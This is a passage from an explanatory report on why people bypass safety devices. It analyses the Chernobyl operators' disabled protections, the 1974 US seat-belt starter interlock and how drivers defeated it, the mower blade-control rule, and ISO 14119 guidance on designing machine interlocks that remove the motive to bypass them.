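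Engineers later calculated from the recorded data that the reserve at 01:22:30 was eight rods. The operators did not have this figure. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to process its measurements, and nobody ran the calculation in the last minutes. A low reserve did not set off an alarm or trip the reactor. The operators thought the minimum reserve was required to help them spread power evenly through the core, and did not know that with too few rods inserted, the emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction.

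On the night, this breach looks at least partly like an error rather than a violation in HSE's terms. INSAG thought the operator probably knew that the reserve was falling, but not how far it had fallen. The limit was a written rule with no device to enforce it, so there was nothing to bypass. Of these safeguards, it was the only one whose breach contributed substantially to the accident.

The test began at 01:23:04. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and nearly all the rods started down from the top of the core. Three seconds later, instruments registered dangerously high power and a very fast rise. The reactor burst within about six more seconds. The protections against high power and fast power rise were working throughout, contrary to Macleod's statement that the staff had disabled most of the emergency shutdown systems. But these protections could only trigger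 the same rod insertion that the button had already started.

INSAG considered this shutdown effect "probably a decisive contributory factor" but did not claim to know what started the power rise. The Kurchatov Institute, a Soviet nuclear research centre, had compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data in 1986 and found that only the rods' effect fitted. The institute that designed the reactor concluded in 1990 that something besides the rods, such as failing pumps, must have contributed. Shteynberg's commission rejected this conclusion because small changes in the assumed starting conditions greatly changed the designers' results.

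### How the two international reports differ

The main changes between the IAEA's 1986 report and the IAEA's 1992 report were these:

| Action by the staff | 1986 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting emergency core cooling | Broke procedures | Permitted, with the chief engineer's approval; no effect on the accident |
| Blocking the two-turbogenerator trip | Removed a trip that would have saved the reactor | Permitted, and required at low power; the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
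| Steam-drum water-level trip | Disabled | One setting not selected, the other still active |
| Running below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | Not forbidden, though it should have been |
| Running all eight main pumps | Unsatisfactory | Not forbidden, though the flow through some pumps was too high |
| Too few rods inserted | Broke the rules | Broke the rules, and was more dangerous than the 1986 report had recognised |

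In 1986, INSAG relied on the Soviet delegation's account. It had learned of the 700 megawatt rule from remarks by Soviet experts, but no such rule existed. The delegation also did not mention that the rods could add reactivity, which some people in the Soviet Union already suspected. On 1 May 1986, five days after the accident, Volkov, a researcher at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director that the reactor's design was responsible, not the operators' actions. That June, according to Shteynberg's commission, a government scientific council chaired by the same director reduced the causes to staff errors.

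In its 1992 report, INSAG still thought the operators' critical actions were "most ill judged". It criticized them most strongly for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. HSE's description of Chernobyl as an exceptional violation still holds in that respect. INSAG also thought that the disabling of protections was treated rather lightly, both by the staff and in the procedures, and gave the 11 hours without emergency cooling as an example.

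The best argument for a link between the bypassing and the accident is that the same willingness to carry on may have led the crew to disconnect the cooling, block the trip and withdraw the rods, even if only the rods mattered physically. This is hard to test, because a crew that had kept every protection switched on would have had the same computer and the same misunderstanding of the rule, and could still have withdrawn rods after the power dropped. Mosey thinks INSAG remained unfair, and argues that the crew were ready to disable safeguards because the industry put electricity first.

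### Dyatlov's objections

After the Soviet authorities released Dyatlov from prison in 1990 because of his health, he argued that the reactor's design was the only cause of the accident. He had a personal stake in the question. He had written the test programme, was in the control room during the explosion, and suffered burns and a severe dose of radiation.

In a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov objected to INSAG's phrase that the emergency shutdown came "just before the sharp rise in power", which he thought implied that a surge was already coming and the shutdown merely made it worse. He wrote that the crew pressed the button calmly because the work was finished, and that the shutdown caused the explosion. The recorded data support him on the timing, since Shteynberg's commission found no event before the button was pressed that required intervention. But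 the commission could not establish why the operator pressed it. In Macleod's account, by contrast, an operator reported a power surge and the shift supervisor reacted to it.

Dyatlov also denied that the 700 megawatt figure was important. He wrote that he had chosen it only because of an earlier plan to check the safety valves in the same programme, a check that needed a lot of steam. He argued that no power level was safe in this reactor, and that 200 megawatts was a normal level that the procedures allowed. The procedures did allow it, but his reason for choosing 700 does not make 200 equally safe. Shteynberg's commission thought the accident might not have happened at the planned power, though it added that nobody had yet done the studies to check.

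He conceded that his staff had let the rod reserve fall below 15, but tried to show that this mattered little. He cited a published estimate that reducing the reserve by 25 rods strengthened the effect of steam on reactivity by 0.5 percentage points. The seven rods between the permitted 15 and the actual eight would then account for

$0.5 \times \frac{7}{25} = 0.14$

percentage points, while the steam effect already present was 2.5 to 3.0. On these figures the operators' breach made the steam effect only about 5% stronger.

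The calculation leaves out the other danger of pulling out more rods, which was that more of them had a column of water underneath and would speed up the reaction when they came down. That part of the breach could have been much more serious than 5%. Dyatlov answered that a properly designed rod would never add reactivity as it went in, wherever it started, and that operators could not be expected to compensate for a fault nobody had told them about. This seems a fair reply to the charge of recklessness, but it does not show that keeping 15 rods in would have made no difference.

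### Jumper wires and permissive procedures

According to the IAEA's 1992 report, operators at Chernobyl could disable some safety systems, bypass automatic trips and suppress alarms, ordinarily by connecting jumper wires to terminals within easy reach. A jumper wire works like the metal bridge a lathe operator fits across a door switch. The plant's *Procedures for Reswitching Keys and Straps of the Engineered Protection and Blocking Systems* allowed most of the changes to settings that staff made on the night of the accident.

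Unlike a lathe operator who tapes a switch and usually knows he is breaking a rule, a reactor operator who blocked the two-turbogenerator trip was following one. He could reasonably have concluded that somebody qualified had checked that it was safe. Nobody had checked this adequately for the test. Shteynberg's commission noted that the regulations did not require the plant's managers to get approval from the reactor's designers or the regulator, and it thought such tests should need approval from both. Macleod reports that the managers had sent the plan to the regulator in January 1986 and took the silence that followed as consent.

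### What changed in the RBMK reactors

INSAG listed the changes to the remaining RBMK reactors in 1992, mostly with the caution that it "has been told" of them. Most of them altered the physics of the reactor or the speed of its shutdown:

- Operators installed up to 90 fixed neutron absorbers in each core, and the plants switched to more enriched fuel, which together weakened the effect of steam on reactivity.
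- New rods no longer left a column of water at the bottom of the core, and they went in fully in 12 seconds instead of 18.
- A separate fast shutdown system with 24 extra rods had to remove more than two β in under 2.5 seconds.
- The normal rod reserve rose to between 43 and 48, with a shutdown at 30, and control rooms got a numerical display of it.
- New rules set a minimum of 700 megawatts for steady operation.

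Dyatlov thought the larger reserve was an odd way to improve safety, since operators could use no more of it than before. He believed the plants had adopted it because they could not fit enough fixed absorbers among the fuel. Even so, he reported that the steam effect had fallen from about 5 β to 0.8 β.

Only one item dealt with bypassing directly. A new operating limit barred staff from bypassing the emergency protection system while the reactor was at power, and a bypass now needed two keys, a form of control covered in a later section. The limit and the keys would have made the two-turbogenerator trip much harder to block. If the authorities had changed nothing else, however, the trip would still have inserted the faulty rods into the same core at 01:23:04.

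Shteynberg's commission reported in 1991, five years after the accident, that most Soviet nuclear plants still used the bonuses and penalties that encouraged staff to choose production over safety when the two conflicted.

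## Two consumer safeguards: the seat-belt starter interlock and the mower blade control

Drivers and people mowing their own lawns have no production targets, but they bypass safeguards too. Two American rules from the 1970s dealt with this in different ways. One required cars that would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts, and Congress ended it after about a year. The other, still in force, requires lawnmowers whose blade stops when the user lets go of the handle.

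### How the interlock worked

Before 1972, only about a fifth of people in American cars with lap belts wore them, according to *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA, which sets safety rules for cars, first tried reminders. From January 1972, new cars without automatic protection such as air bags had a light and buzzer that came on if the driver set off unbelted. The sensor detected only whether the belt had been buckled or pulled out of its reel. Drivers silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt once and tucking it behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it.

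For cars built from 15 August 1973, mostly 1974 models, NHTSA required a circuit that kept the starter motor from turning until the driver and any passenger in the other front seat had each sat down and then pulled out or buckled the belt. They had to repeat this sequence for every start, and a belt left buckled from the day before did not count. The new cars also had a one-piece belt, so people could no longer wear the lap part and leave the shoulder part detached.

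NHTSA meant the interlock as a stopgap until carmakers could fit air bags or other automatic protection, and it did little testing beforehand. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a history of belt technology, found only one earlier trial that NHTSA had funded, using rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, 49% and 51% in cars with two kinds of reminder, and 56% in cars with the interlock. The small difference between the interlock and the reminders was not statistically significant. About a third of drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

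The interlock inconvenienced drivers beyond the few seconds it takes to buckle up. They had to wear a belt that many found uncomfortable, or at least pull it out, even to warm up the engine or move the car in the driveway. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could also stop the car from starting, because it triggered the sensor meant to detect a passenger.

### What happened to belt use

Westefeld and Phillips sent observers to street intersections in 19 metropolitan areas to look into stopped cars. They checked the model year against the licence plate. Their follow-up, *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (1976), continued the count until June 1975. The table shows the share of drivers and front passengers wearing belts.

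| | February 1974 | October 1974 | June 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 cars, lap and shoulder belt | 64% | 41% | 35% |
| 1974 cars, any belt | 76% | 51% | 43% |
| 1973 cars, lap and shoulder belt | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| 1973 cars, any belt | 27% | 28% | 20% |
| 1975 cars, any belt | – | – | 40% |

Use of any belt was initially 49 percentage points higher in the interlock cars than in the 1973 cars. The gap had shrunk to 23 points by October 1974 and was still 23 points in June 1975, because belt use also fell in the older cars. *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems* (Robertson, 1975) found a similar difference at 138 sites, with 59% of drivers belted in 1974 cars and 28% in 1973 cars.

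The new belt probably accounts for some of the rise in people wearing both parts. Some 1975 cars had the one-piece belt but no working reminder, and 22% of their drivers said they usually wore both parts, far more than in 1973 cars. However, only 24% wore any belt, close to the figure for 1973 cars. The one-piece belt therefore seems to have led people who wore only the lap part to wear both, while the interlock brought in new belt wearers. This comparison is rough because drivers who disliked belts may have asked the dealer to disconnect everything before delivery.

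### How drivers bypassed it, and why

In telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars, a third said that somebody had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% fooled it at least some of the time, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs. Unplugging the sensor took one action and lasted until somebody plugged it back in, but because of the sequence logic, drivers who fooled the system had to do so at every start. A further 23% had an intact interlock but would have liked to disable it, and the most common reason they hadn't was that they had not got around to it.

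The longer drivers had owned the car, the more likely they were to report a disabled interlock. The share rose from 30% in the first six months to 40% after 15 to 18 months. People who drove more also reported it more often. Among those covering at least 20,000 miles a year, 43% did, compared with 28% of those covering under 10,000. Frequent drivers had more to gain from bypassing the interlock, but they also had a higher risk of a crash.

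Most of the reasons were practical. Of all drivers interviewed, 12% cited inconvenience, 12% physical discomfort, 11% short trips, 8% a feeling of being trapped, and 6% wanting to start the engine for some other purpose. Only 5%, or about one in nine of those who bypassed the device, said they were opposed on principle. This is surprising because resentment at being forced to buckle up was a major reason the requirement ended.

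Of the drivers interviewed, 19% also reported that the interlock had malfunctioned, and 9% had a car that would not start even after they had fastened the belt. About half of those who reported a malfunction were still driving with the fault. A driver stranded by a fault has a strong reason to unplug the device, whatever they think of seat belts.

Westefeld and Phillips considered discomfort the most promising thing to fix. Among drivers with no comfort complaints, 72% usually wore both belts, compared with 7% of those with the most complaints. But the relationship is partly circular, because the discomfort score counted bypassing the interlock for comfort as a complaint. Drivers who rarely wear a belt may also be more likely to call it uncomfortable.

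### Why Congress ended the requirement

Among the drivers interviewed, 59% had an unfavourable impression of the interlock and 36% a favourable one. Even among those who usually wore both belts, 41% disliked it. Some people who felt forced to buckle up wrote to Congress, which in 1974 barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Owners and dealers could remove the interlocks already fitted. From February 1975, new cars needed only a light and a buzzer lasting four to eight seconds, with no check on the order of events.

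On one reading, Congress abandoned a device that worked. In October 1974, after months of declining belt use, people in 1974 cars were still about eight times as likely as those in 1973 cars to wear both belts. Among drivers who said they seldom or never used a belt in an older car, 52% reported using one in their 1974 car. The brief reminder that replaced the interlock had almost no effect in a test with rental cars in Phoenix, where 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

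The other reading is that the interlock was already failing, and that the anger it caused cost the public a better device. For a short period carmakers delivered 1975 cars with the starter interlock disconnected but the sequence logic, light and continuous buzzer still working. The 1976 survey compared these with other 1975 cars, using interviews from that December:

| System when the car was delivered | Usually wore a belt | Disabled the system | Fooled it |
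|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 50% | 36% | 12% |
| Continuous light and buzzer, with sequence logic | 70% | 20% | 16% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 33% | 4% | 4% |
| None | 24% | – | – |

On these figures, the continuous reminder led to more belt use than the interlock, and fewer people disabled it. A driver in a hurry could start the car, hear the buzzer and buckle up on the way, and so had less reason to unplug the system. Because Congress limited the buzzer as well as the interlock, NHTSA could not require the continuous reminder either.

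The comparison was not an experiment, however, and it relied on drivers remembering how the car had worked when they received it, often ten months earlier. When the researchers identified Ford and General Motors cars by serial number instead of relying on drivers' memory, belt use in June 1975 was not significantly higher in cars built with the interlock than in cars built with the brief reminder. Owners could legally have the interlock removed by then, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would have worked under a continuing mandate, but it suggests that people had not acquired a lasting habit.

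Later figures suggest the same. A survey reported a few years afterwards in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet put belt use at 29.2% in 1974 cars and 21.1% in 1976 cars. Robertson's *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* found that about two-thirds of drivers were unbelted in 1974 to 1976 models, and over three-quarters in older cars. The lead in belt use had shrunk from 49 points to around ten.

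Westefeld and Phillips sorted drivers of 1975 cars by their attitude to belts. Among those opposed, 9% wore a belt in interlock cars and 5% in cars with the brief reminder. Among neutral drivers, 54% and 15% did. Their measure of attitude included whether the driver fooled the system, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, it seems likely that the interlock mainly increased belt use among people who had no objection to belts but didn't bother with them, while determined opponents unplugged it.

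### Later laws and a gentler interlock

American belt use later rose by other means. In 1984, states began passing laws that required drivers to buckle up. According to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, 11% of drivers wore seat belts in 1980 and 49% did in 1990. Among adults in front seats, belt use reached 91.3% in 2025. Fines appear to have helped. Around 1998, belt use averaged six percentage points higher in states where the fine and court costs totaled at least $30.

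These laws were compulsory too, and they lasted. Belts had become more comfortable by then and the public more convinced of their value, so the comparison with 1974 is imperfect. But a traffic law also has no device to disconnect, and it never prevents a belted driver from starting the car. Under the cost-benefit model, penalties can work here because a driver gains much less by leaving off a belt than an operator gains by blocking a slow door, so a modest fine can outweigh the gain.

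Carmakers also tried belts that fastened themselves. Motorised shoulder belts ran along a track above the door, but people still had to fasten the lap belt by hand, and anyone who forgot could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. General Motors attached the whole belt to the door so that it closed around the occupant. Most people unlatched it to get out and then used it as an ordinary belt, although surveys still found higher belt use. Air bags, which supplement the belt, eventually provided protection that required no action.

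The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has since tested a milder interlock that General Motors offered on some 2015 cars sold to fleets. The engine starts normally, but the driver cannot shift into gear for 30 seconds unless the people in front have buckled up. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the researchers recruited 32 Maryland drivers who had recently been cited for not wearing a belt and who admitted they did not always wear one. The drivers thought they were comparing trim levels. In the first week, all of them drove a car with a long-lasting reminder. In the second, half drove one with the gearshift interlock and the rest kept the reminder.

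Belt use rose from 85% to 89% of travel in the interlock group and fell from 77% to 69% in the reminder group. Two-thirds of the 12-point difference between these changes therefore comes from the decline in the group that kept the same reminder, and with 16 drivers in each group that decline may be chance. Six of the 16 drivers with the interlock bypassed it at least once, by sitting on the belt, waiting out the 30 seconds or unbuckling during the trip.

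IIHS estimated that gearshift interlocks in all cars could save at least 718 lives a year. One week in a borrowed car is a weak basis for that estimate, because drivers are less likely to disable a device in somebody else's car and because bypassing in 1974 built up over months. About 80% of participants found the interlock acceptable, a much better result than in 1974, but only 32% favoured one that blocked the ignition. The interlock at first stopped all 16 participants who said they always wore a belt, because they were used to shifting into gear before buckling up.

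US law has loosened since 1974. A 2012 act allowed reminders longer than eight seconds and the use of interlocks to meet federal safety requirements. But in 2013 NHTSA turned down BMW's petition to use an interlock to meet some requirements, saying it needed more research on whether interlocks increase belt use. NHTSA had not yet strengthened its reminder rules when IIHS reported the gearshift test.

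### The mower rule of 1979

In the late 1970s, the blades of walk-behind power mowers injured about 77,000 Americans a year, about 9,900 of whom lost at least one finger or toe. Many accidents began with a clogged mower. The safety sheet *Power Lawnmowers* describes users who reached into the grass chute with the engine running because they did not want to restart it.

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission issued a rule in 1979 to prevent mower blade injuries. The blade may turn only while the user holds a control, usually a bar against the handle, and must stop within three seconds of release. Restarting it must require a second control or action, to prevent accidental starts. The three-second limit was a compromise between cost and the time people took to reach the blade in tests, which was as little as 2.0 seconds in one study and shorter in others.

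The simplest way to stop a blade is to stop the engine, but the user of a pull-cord mower would then have to pull the cord again after every interruption, such as emptying the grass bag or moving a branch. The original rule did not allow this design. A mower with only a manual starter had to stop the blade and keep the engine running, normally with a clutch and brake. If the control did stop the engine, the mower had to have a powered restart.

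The Consumer Product Safety Commission included the power-restart requirement "to remove the motivation to disable the blade control", according to its *Findings* (2013), which reprints the explanation it gave in 1979. The Commission had considered letting the control stop an engine with a manual starter, but rejected this and other alternatives as unfeasible or less effective. When mower makers challenged the rule in court, Gee (1980) wrote in *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* that the engine provision was meant to reduce "the temptation for consumers to disable the blade-control mechanism".

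The mower makers objected to another part of the rule, a test that foot shields must not catch on bumps in the ground. They did not dispute that people remove safeguards that get in the way, and owners had taken off shields that caught. But they argued that an owner who does so has chosen the risk. Gee replied that Congress had meant the Commission to count injuries from foreseeable misuse, and that there was no evidence owners understood the risk accurately. He cited a 1979 decision that the Transportation Secretary, when requiring automatic restraints in cars, had to consider whether people would try to deactivate them.

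The court upheld the shield test and the requirement that the blade stop within three seconds. It struck down a foot-access test at the grass chute because, in a study of 36 foot injuries, only one had happened at the chute while the user was holding the handle.

### The exception Congress added in 1981

The Commission estimated that a brake and clutch, which let the engine keep running while the blade stops, would add $32.50 to the price of a manual-start mower, and that the rule as a whole would raise the price of the cheapest type by about 30%. It put the yearly cost of the blade-control requirements at $167 million and the yearly savings in injury costs at $165 million, not counting pain and suffering.

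Congress changed the requirement in 1981, before it took effect. The change came from that year's budget act, according to a footnote in LegalFix's copy of the regulation, *Walk-behind rotary power mower controls*. A manual-start mower may now stop its engine along with the blade if the starter is within 24 inches of the top of the handle, or if a foot shield surrounds the whole mower. The first condition keeps the user behind the mower, away from the blade, while restarting it. But the user still has to pull the cord, so the incentive that the Commission had tried to remove came back.

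The Commission's own figures allow a rough estimate of whether that was a bad trade. Mowers with an electric starter, which needed no clutch, would cost at least $13 more under the rule. If a manual mower that stops its engine costs about the same to equip, the exception saves $32.50 − $13 = $19.50 per mower. Dividing $165 million by the 5.4 million mowers sold in a year gives about $31 of avoided injury costs per mower. If a share *t* of owners disable the control because of the cord, the loss is $31t$ dollars, so the exception saves money as long as

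$t < \frac{19.50}{31} \approx 0.63$

The cheaper mower is thus the better choice unless at least about 63% of owners disable the control. If counting pain and suffering doubled the value of each avoided injury, that threshold would fall to about 31%. A third of drivers disabled the 1974 interlock, so a share that high is possible, though a belt is uncomfortable throughout a journey, while a pull cord is only an occasional nuisance. Price also matters, because some people would have kept an old mower with no blade control rather than pay 30% more.

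The rule took effect in mid-1982, and the exception remains in the 2026 text of the regulation, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Walk-behind rotary power mower controls* (2026). According to LSU AgCenter's *Lawnmower Safety Standards*, releasing the bar stops the engine on less expensive mowers and disengages a clutch on more expensive ones.

The Commission forecast that the blade control would prevent 46,500 injuries a year, but it assumed the original rule, so the figure cannot show how well the amended one has worked. Comparing how often owners tie down the bar on each type of mower would be a better test of whether the Commission was right about bypassing than counting injuries, which alone would not settle the question. The comparison would need to allow for the possibility that people who pay more for a mower are also more careful.

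### What each device asked of the user

| | 1974 seat-belt interlock | Mower control with a clutch | Mower control that stops the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| To start | Sit down, then pull out or buckle the belt | Start the engine, then engage the blade | Hold the bar and pull the cord |
| During use | Wear the belt | Hold the bar | Hold the bar |
| After an interruption | Repeat the sequence | Engage the blade again, which takes a few seconds | Pull the cord again |
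| Gain from bypassing | Comfort, and freedom to start the car for other purposes | A few seconds per stop | The effort of restarting |

People pushing a mower already have their hands on the handle, so holding a bar there takes little extra effort. The control acts only when they let go, and on a mower with a blade clutch it delays them by a few seconds. The seat-belt interlock made most drivers start wearing a belt and put up with the discomfort for the whole trip. It also checked the belt before the engine started, when an unbelted driver was in no danger, so it got in the way of warming up the car and annoyed even people who always buckled up before reaching the road.

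The Commission also had an easier task, since almost nobody wants a mower blade to keep spinning after they walk away. Many drivers in 1974 did not want to wear a belt at all, and no redesign of the starter could have changed that. A more comfortable belt might have made them less reluctant, and the continuous buzzer seems to have given people less reason to tamper.

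## Designs that remove the reason to bypass

The user of a mower with a blade clutch loses only a few seconds at each stop, so tying down the bar saves very little time. Under ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocking devices, designers of industrial machines should likewise reduce the reason to bypass an interlock before they try to make its switch harder to defeat.

### The procedure in ISO 14119

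Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a page by a maker of interlocks, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose and install the interlock properly. For example, a switch that any magnet or piece of metal can trigger is acceptable only if nobody is likely to defeat it.
2. Ask whether anyone would have a motive to defeat it. If not, stop here.
3. If so, remove or reduce the motive by changing the design or by adding an operating mode for the task that causes it. If this succeeds, stop here.
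4. If a motive remains, add measures that make defeat harder, such as coded switches, which the next section covers.

This procedure is from the 2013 edition of ISO 14119. The 2024 edition keeps the same order, and ISO does not list the procedure among the main changes. European countries use the 2024 text as EN ISO 14119:2025. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, describes a June 2026 amendment as editorial.

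Step 2 begins with a list of everything people do at the machine. The table on Pilz's poster lists nine tasks: first start-up, program tests, set-up, machining, swarf removal, changing workpieces, troubleshooting, spot checks, and measuring or fine adjustment. For lathes, the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Principles for CNC Machine Tools* (2011) adds work on the tool magazine, programming and repair. The designer then uses the table of benefits described earlier to find any task that is easier, or only possible, without the safeguard. Rare jobs belong on the list too, because operators often leave a bypass in place after the job that prompted it.

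The procedure ends at step 2 if the designer concludes that nobody would gain from an open door, and a designer who is short of time or has never run the machine can easily conclude that. Fortress Safety complained that the committee redrafting the standard was concentrating on step 4 and neglecting why operators defeat interlocks. It warned that when designers only make defeat harder, the problem "just moves elsewhere". The company sells interlocks, so it had some commercial reason to argue the opposite.

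European law gives the procedure some force. The EU's Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and KANBrief argues that operators can be expected to defeat a protective device that obstructs the work. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, an article for the German accident insurers, Hofmann (2022) says that a machine with a high incentive to bypass counts as unsafe and that companies must not operate it.

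### Removing the hazard, or the need to go near it

The most thorough redesign removes the hazard, so there is nothing to guard. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summarized this in the 1970s as "What you don't have, can't leak." Chemical companies stored large quantities of flammable and poisonous liquids and relied on trips and alarms to keep them contained. Kletz wanted them to ask first whether they needed so much. A plant could use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, or use it at a lower temperature or pressure. Engineers call this inherently safer design.

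Keeping less hazardous material in a process limits the harm from a bypass, because operators cannot switch this protection off. If an operator blocks the level trip on a tank holding 50 tonnes of solvent, he can flood the site, but if the process holds only 50 litres, the same act causes a spill that someone can mop up. Similarly, the new control rods in the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors made shutdown safer no matter which trips the staff had blocked.

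Machinery standards also put inherently safe design first. In her doctoral thesis on bypassing, Haghighi (2020) gives the order as safe design, guards, protective devices, warnings, working procedures and personal protective equipment. For example, a clamp that opens only 4 millimetres leaves no room for a finger, so it needs no guard.

A lathe has to spin metal and cut it, so its designer can't remove the hazard but can remove some of the reasons to approach it. An automatic loader can change the workpieces and a probe inside the cabinet can measure them, so the operator no longer has to open the door for either job.

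According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, investigations found that automating machine tools had moved accidents from normal running to jobs such as set-up and troubleshooting. People no longer had to intervene during production, but the machines became so complex that even specialists had accidents while repairing faults. An automatic loader can therefore eliminate 40 easy door openings a shift but add a difficult one every few days, when a part jams in its gripper. The designer still has to provide a safe way to clear that jam.

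### Working with the door open

For such jobs, the maker can provide a special operating mode. According to Haghighi, selecting this mode should turn off all the others, so that the automatic program cannot start while somebody is inside. The machine should then move only at reduced speed or while the operator holds a control. The ILO Encyclopaedia adds that the machine should make only the movement the operator asks for, and only for as long as the operator asks for it.

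The control is often an enabling device, a hand-held switch with three positions. The machine can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the operator lets go, or squeezes hard enough to reach the third position, because a person who is frightened or receiving an electric shock may clench their hand instead of opening it.

The mode gives the operator a permitted way to bring a tool slowly up to the metal and watch the tip arrive. Without it, he would have to block the door switch and use a mode designed for a closed door, in which one wrong command could move the tool at full speed. Some operators already do something similar. Procter reports that, in the HSE study of computer-controlled machine tools, they said they worked safely without guards by keeping their distance and running the machine slowly. But nothing stops a machine run this way if the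 operator slips or presses the wrong button.

The speed limit determines which jobs the mode is good for. A piece of metal that comes loose at radius *r* from the centre of a chuck turning *n* times a second flies off at

$v = 2\pi r n$

A piece that comes loose 10 centimetres from the axis of a machine turning at 50 revolutions a minute moves at about 0.5 metres per second and drops to the floor. At 1,500 revolutions a minute it moves at almost 16 metres per second, with 900 times the energy. The law firm Irwin Mitchell describes an HSE prosecution in which a machine flung out pieces of metal. The company had left off guards that would have prevented this by limiting the machine to 50 revolutions a minute.

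At 50 revolutions a minute, though, the surface of a bar 5 centimetres thick passes the tool at only about 8 metres a minute, while modern tools usually cut steel at well over 100 metres a minute. A mode limited to that speed doesn't help an operator who wants to watch a real cut or smooth a part with emery cloth, which was the problem with the German lathe described earlier. The designer could raise the speed limit for that job and add other protection, or let the operator do the job with the door shut.

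Haghighi also describes a mode for watching production, proposed by Blaise and Welitz in 2010. Authorised staff may stand in a marked observation zone while the machine runs with some protections off. They wear protective equipment against the remaining risks, have a stop control within the zone, and must stop the machine before changing modes. This mode serves people who need to see the process at full speed. However, it relies on protective equipment, which is the last resort in the usual order of safety measures, so it makes sense only where a window or camera won't do.

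### Seeing the work and reaching it sooner

If an operator opens the door only to see inside, the designer can improve the view. Procter recommends scratch-resistant, easily replaced windows where the operator looks, because flying swarf soon clouds a clear panel. Better lighting inside the cabinet can help, as can a camera with a screen outside, if the camera is protected from chips and cutting fluid. Haghighi's literature review adds mirrors and better viewing angles. These measures help mainly during set-up and testing, when the cutting fluid is off.

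For someone who has to reach in often, a light curtain can replace the door. The operator of a press with a curtain puts in a part, withdraws his hands and starts the stroke, with nothing to open or close. But the press has to stop before his hand can get from the curtain to the danger, so the curtain must stand at least this far away:

$S = KT + C$

Here *K* is the speed of the approaching hand or body, *T* is the time from breaking the beam to a full stop, and *C* is an allowance for how far fingers can reach through the beams before the curtain detects them. Designers commonly take 2 metres per second for a hand. A press that stops in 0.15 seconds needs a curtain 30 centimetres away plus the allowance, which is practical. A lathe chuck that takes three seconds to stop would need a curtain 4.8 metres away, even at the lower speed of 1.6 metres per second that designers use for a person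 walking up. A light curtain also lets chips and fluid through. A lathe therefore needs its door, and the designer has to make the door faster to use.

The formula from the section on how operators decide gives an idea of how much faster. In that example, the operator's expected losses from bypassing came to 2.55 minutes a shift, so he has no reason to bypass if the door costs him less than that. If he opens it *n* times and loses *t* seconds each time, the condition is

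$\frac{nt}{60} < 2.55$, or $nt < 153$

At 40 openings a shift, the door would have to delay the operator by less than four seconds each time to remove his reason to bypass it. If a stronger chuck brake halved the original 45-second delay, he could still save 15 minutes a shift by blocking the switch. A partial improvement saves time for operators who already comply, but may persuade very few of the others to stop bypassing the interlock. It also matters whether the designer can reduce the number of openings (*n*) as well as the delay per opening (*t*).

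Smaller annoyances can also give operators a reason to bypass a guard. Haghighi found complaints in the literature about guards that were heavy, had sharp edges, or had to come off every time someone greased a bearing. The simple remedies suggested include hinges so that nobody has to lift a large guard, handles at a comfortable height, a single fastener, and trays to catch the debris that collects behind the guard. The designer could also move the greasing point outside the guard so that the fitter doesn't need to remove the guard.

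### Clearing chips on a lathe, before and after

Suppose long, stringy chips wind around the tool and workpiece on a lathe 12 times a shift. Each time, the operator presses stop, waits for the chuck to stop, opens the door, pulls the chips out with a hook, shuts the door and restarts. Stopping and using the door take 45 seconds. The program also goes back to the beginning after a stop, as the HSE researchers found on some machines, and repeating the earlier cuts takes another minute. He loses 105 seconds each time, or 21 minutes a shift. With the door's interlock switch blocked, he can hook the chips out while the lathe runs and lose none of this time, but his hand will be close to a turning chuck.

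The numbers are invented, but the redesign follows the ISO order. The designer first asks why anyone has to clear chips by hand. A tool shaped to break chips into short pieces, and a jet of fluid to wash them onto a conveyor, might reduce the tangles from 12 to 4. Next, the maker changes the control software so the program resumes where it stopped, which removes the extra minute. Last, a stronger brake and a lighter door reduce the 45 seconds to 15.

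| Lathe | Tangles per shift | Time lost per tangle | Time lost per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 105 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Chips break and wash away | 4 | 105 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Program resumes where it stopped | 4 | 45 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Faster brake and door | 4 | 15 seconds | 1 minute |

Only the last change brings the loss below 2.55 minutes. A maker who stopped after the first two would remove six-sevenths of the delay, but operators might still block the switch.

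Even the final figure is too high if the operator opens the same door for other jobs. Opening it another 28 times a shift to load and measure parts, at 15 seconds each time, would add seven minutes. Blocking the switch saves him the wait on all of these jobs, so the designer has to add up the time lost over every task behind the door. This lathe would also need the automatic loader and the measuring probe.

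For the tangles that remain, the maker could provide a narrow opening in the guard and a hook that fits through it, an accessory the ILO Encyclopaedia describes. The machinist mentioned earlier used a stick to keep his hand away from the cutter while clearing swarf, but his hand could follow the stick, and he almost lost a finger. If the opening is too small for a hand, the operator can clear chips during a cut without bypassing the interlock.

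If the chip problem had no such solution, the maker would move on to step 4. Here, the maker would add a coded switch only after removing most of the reason to defeat it.

### Table saws that stop on contact with skin

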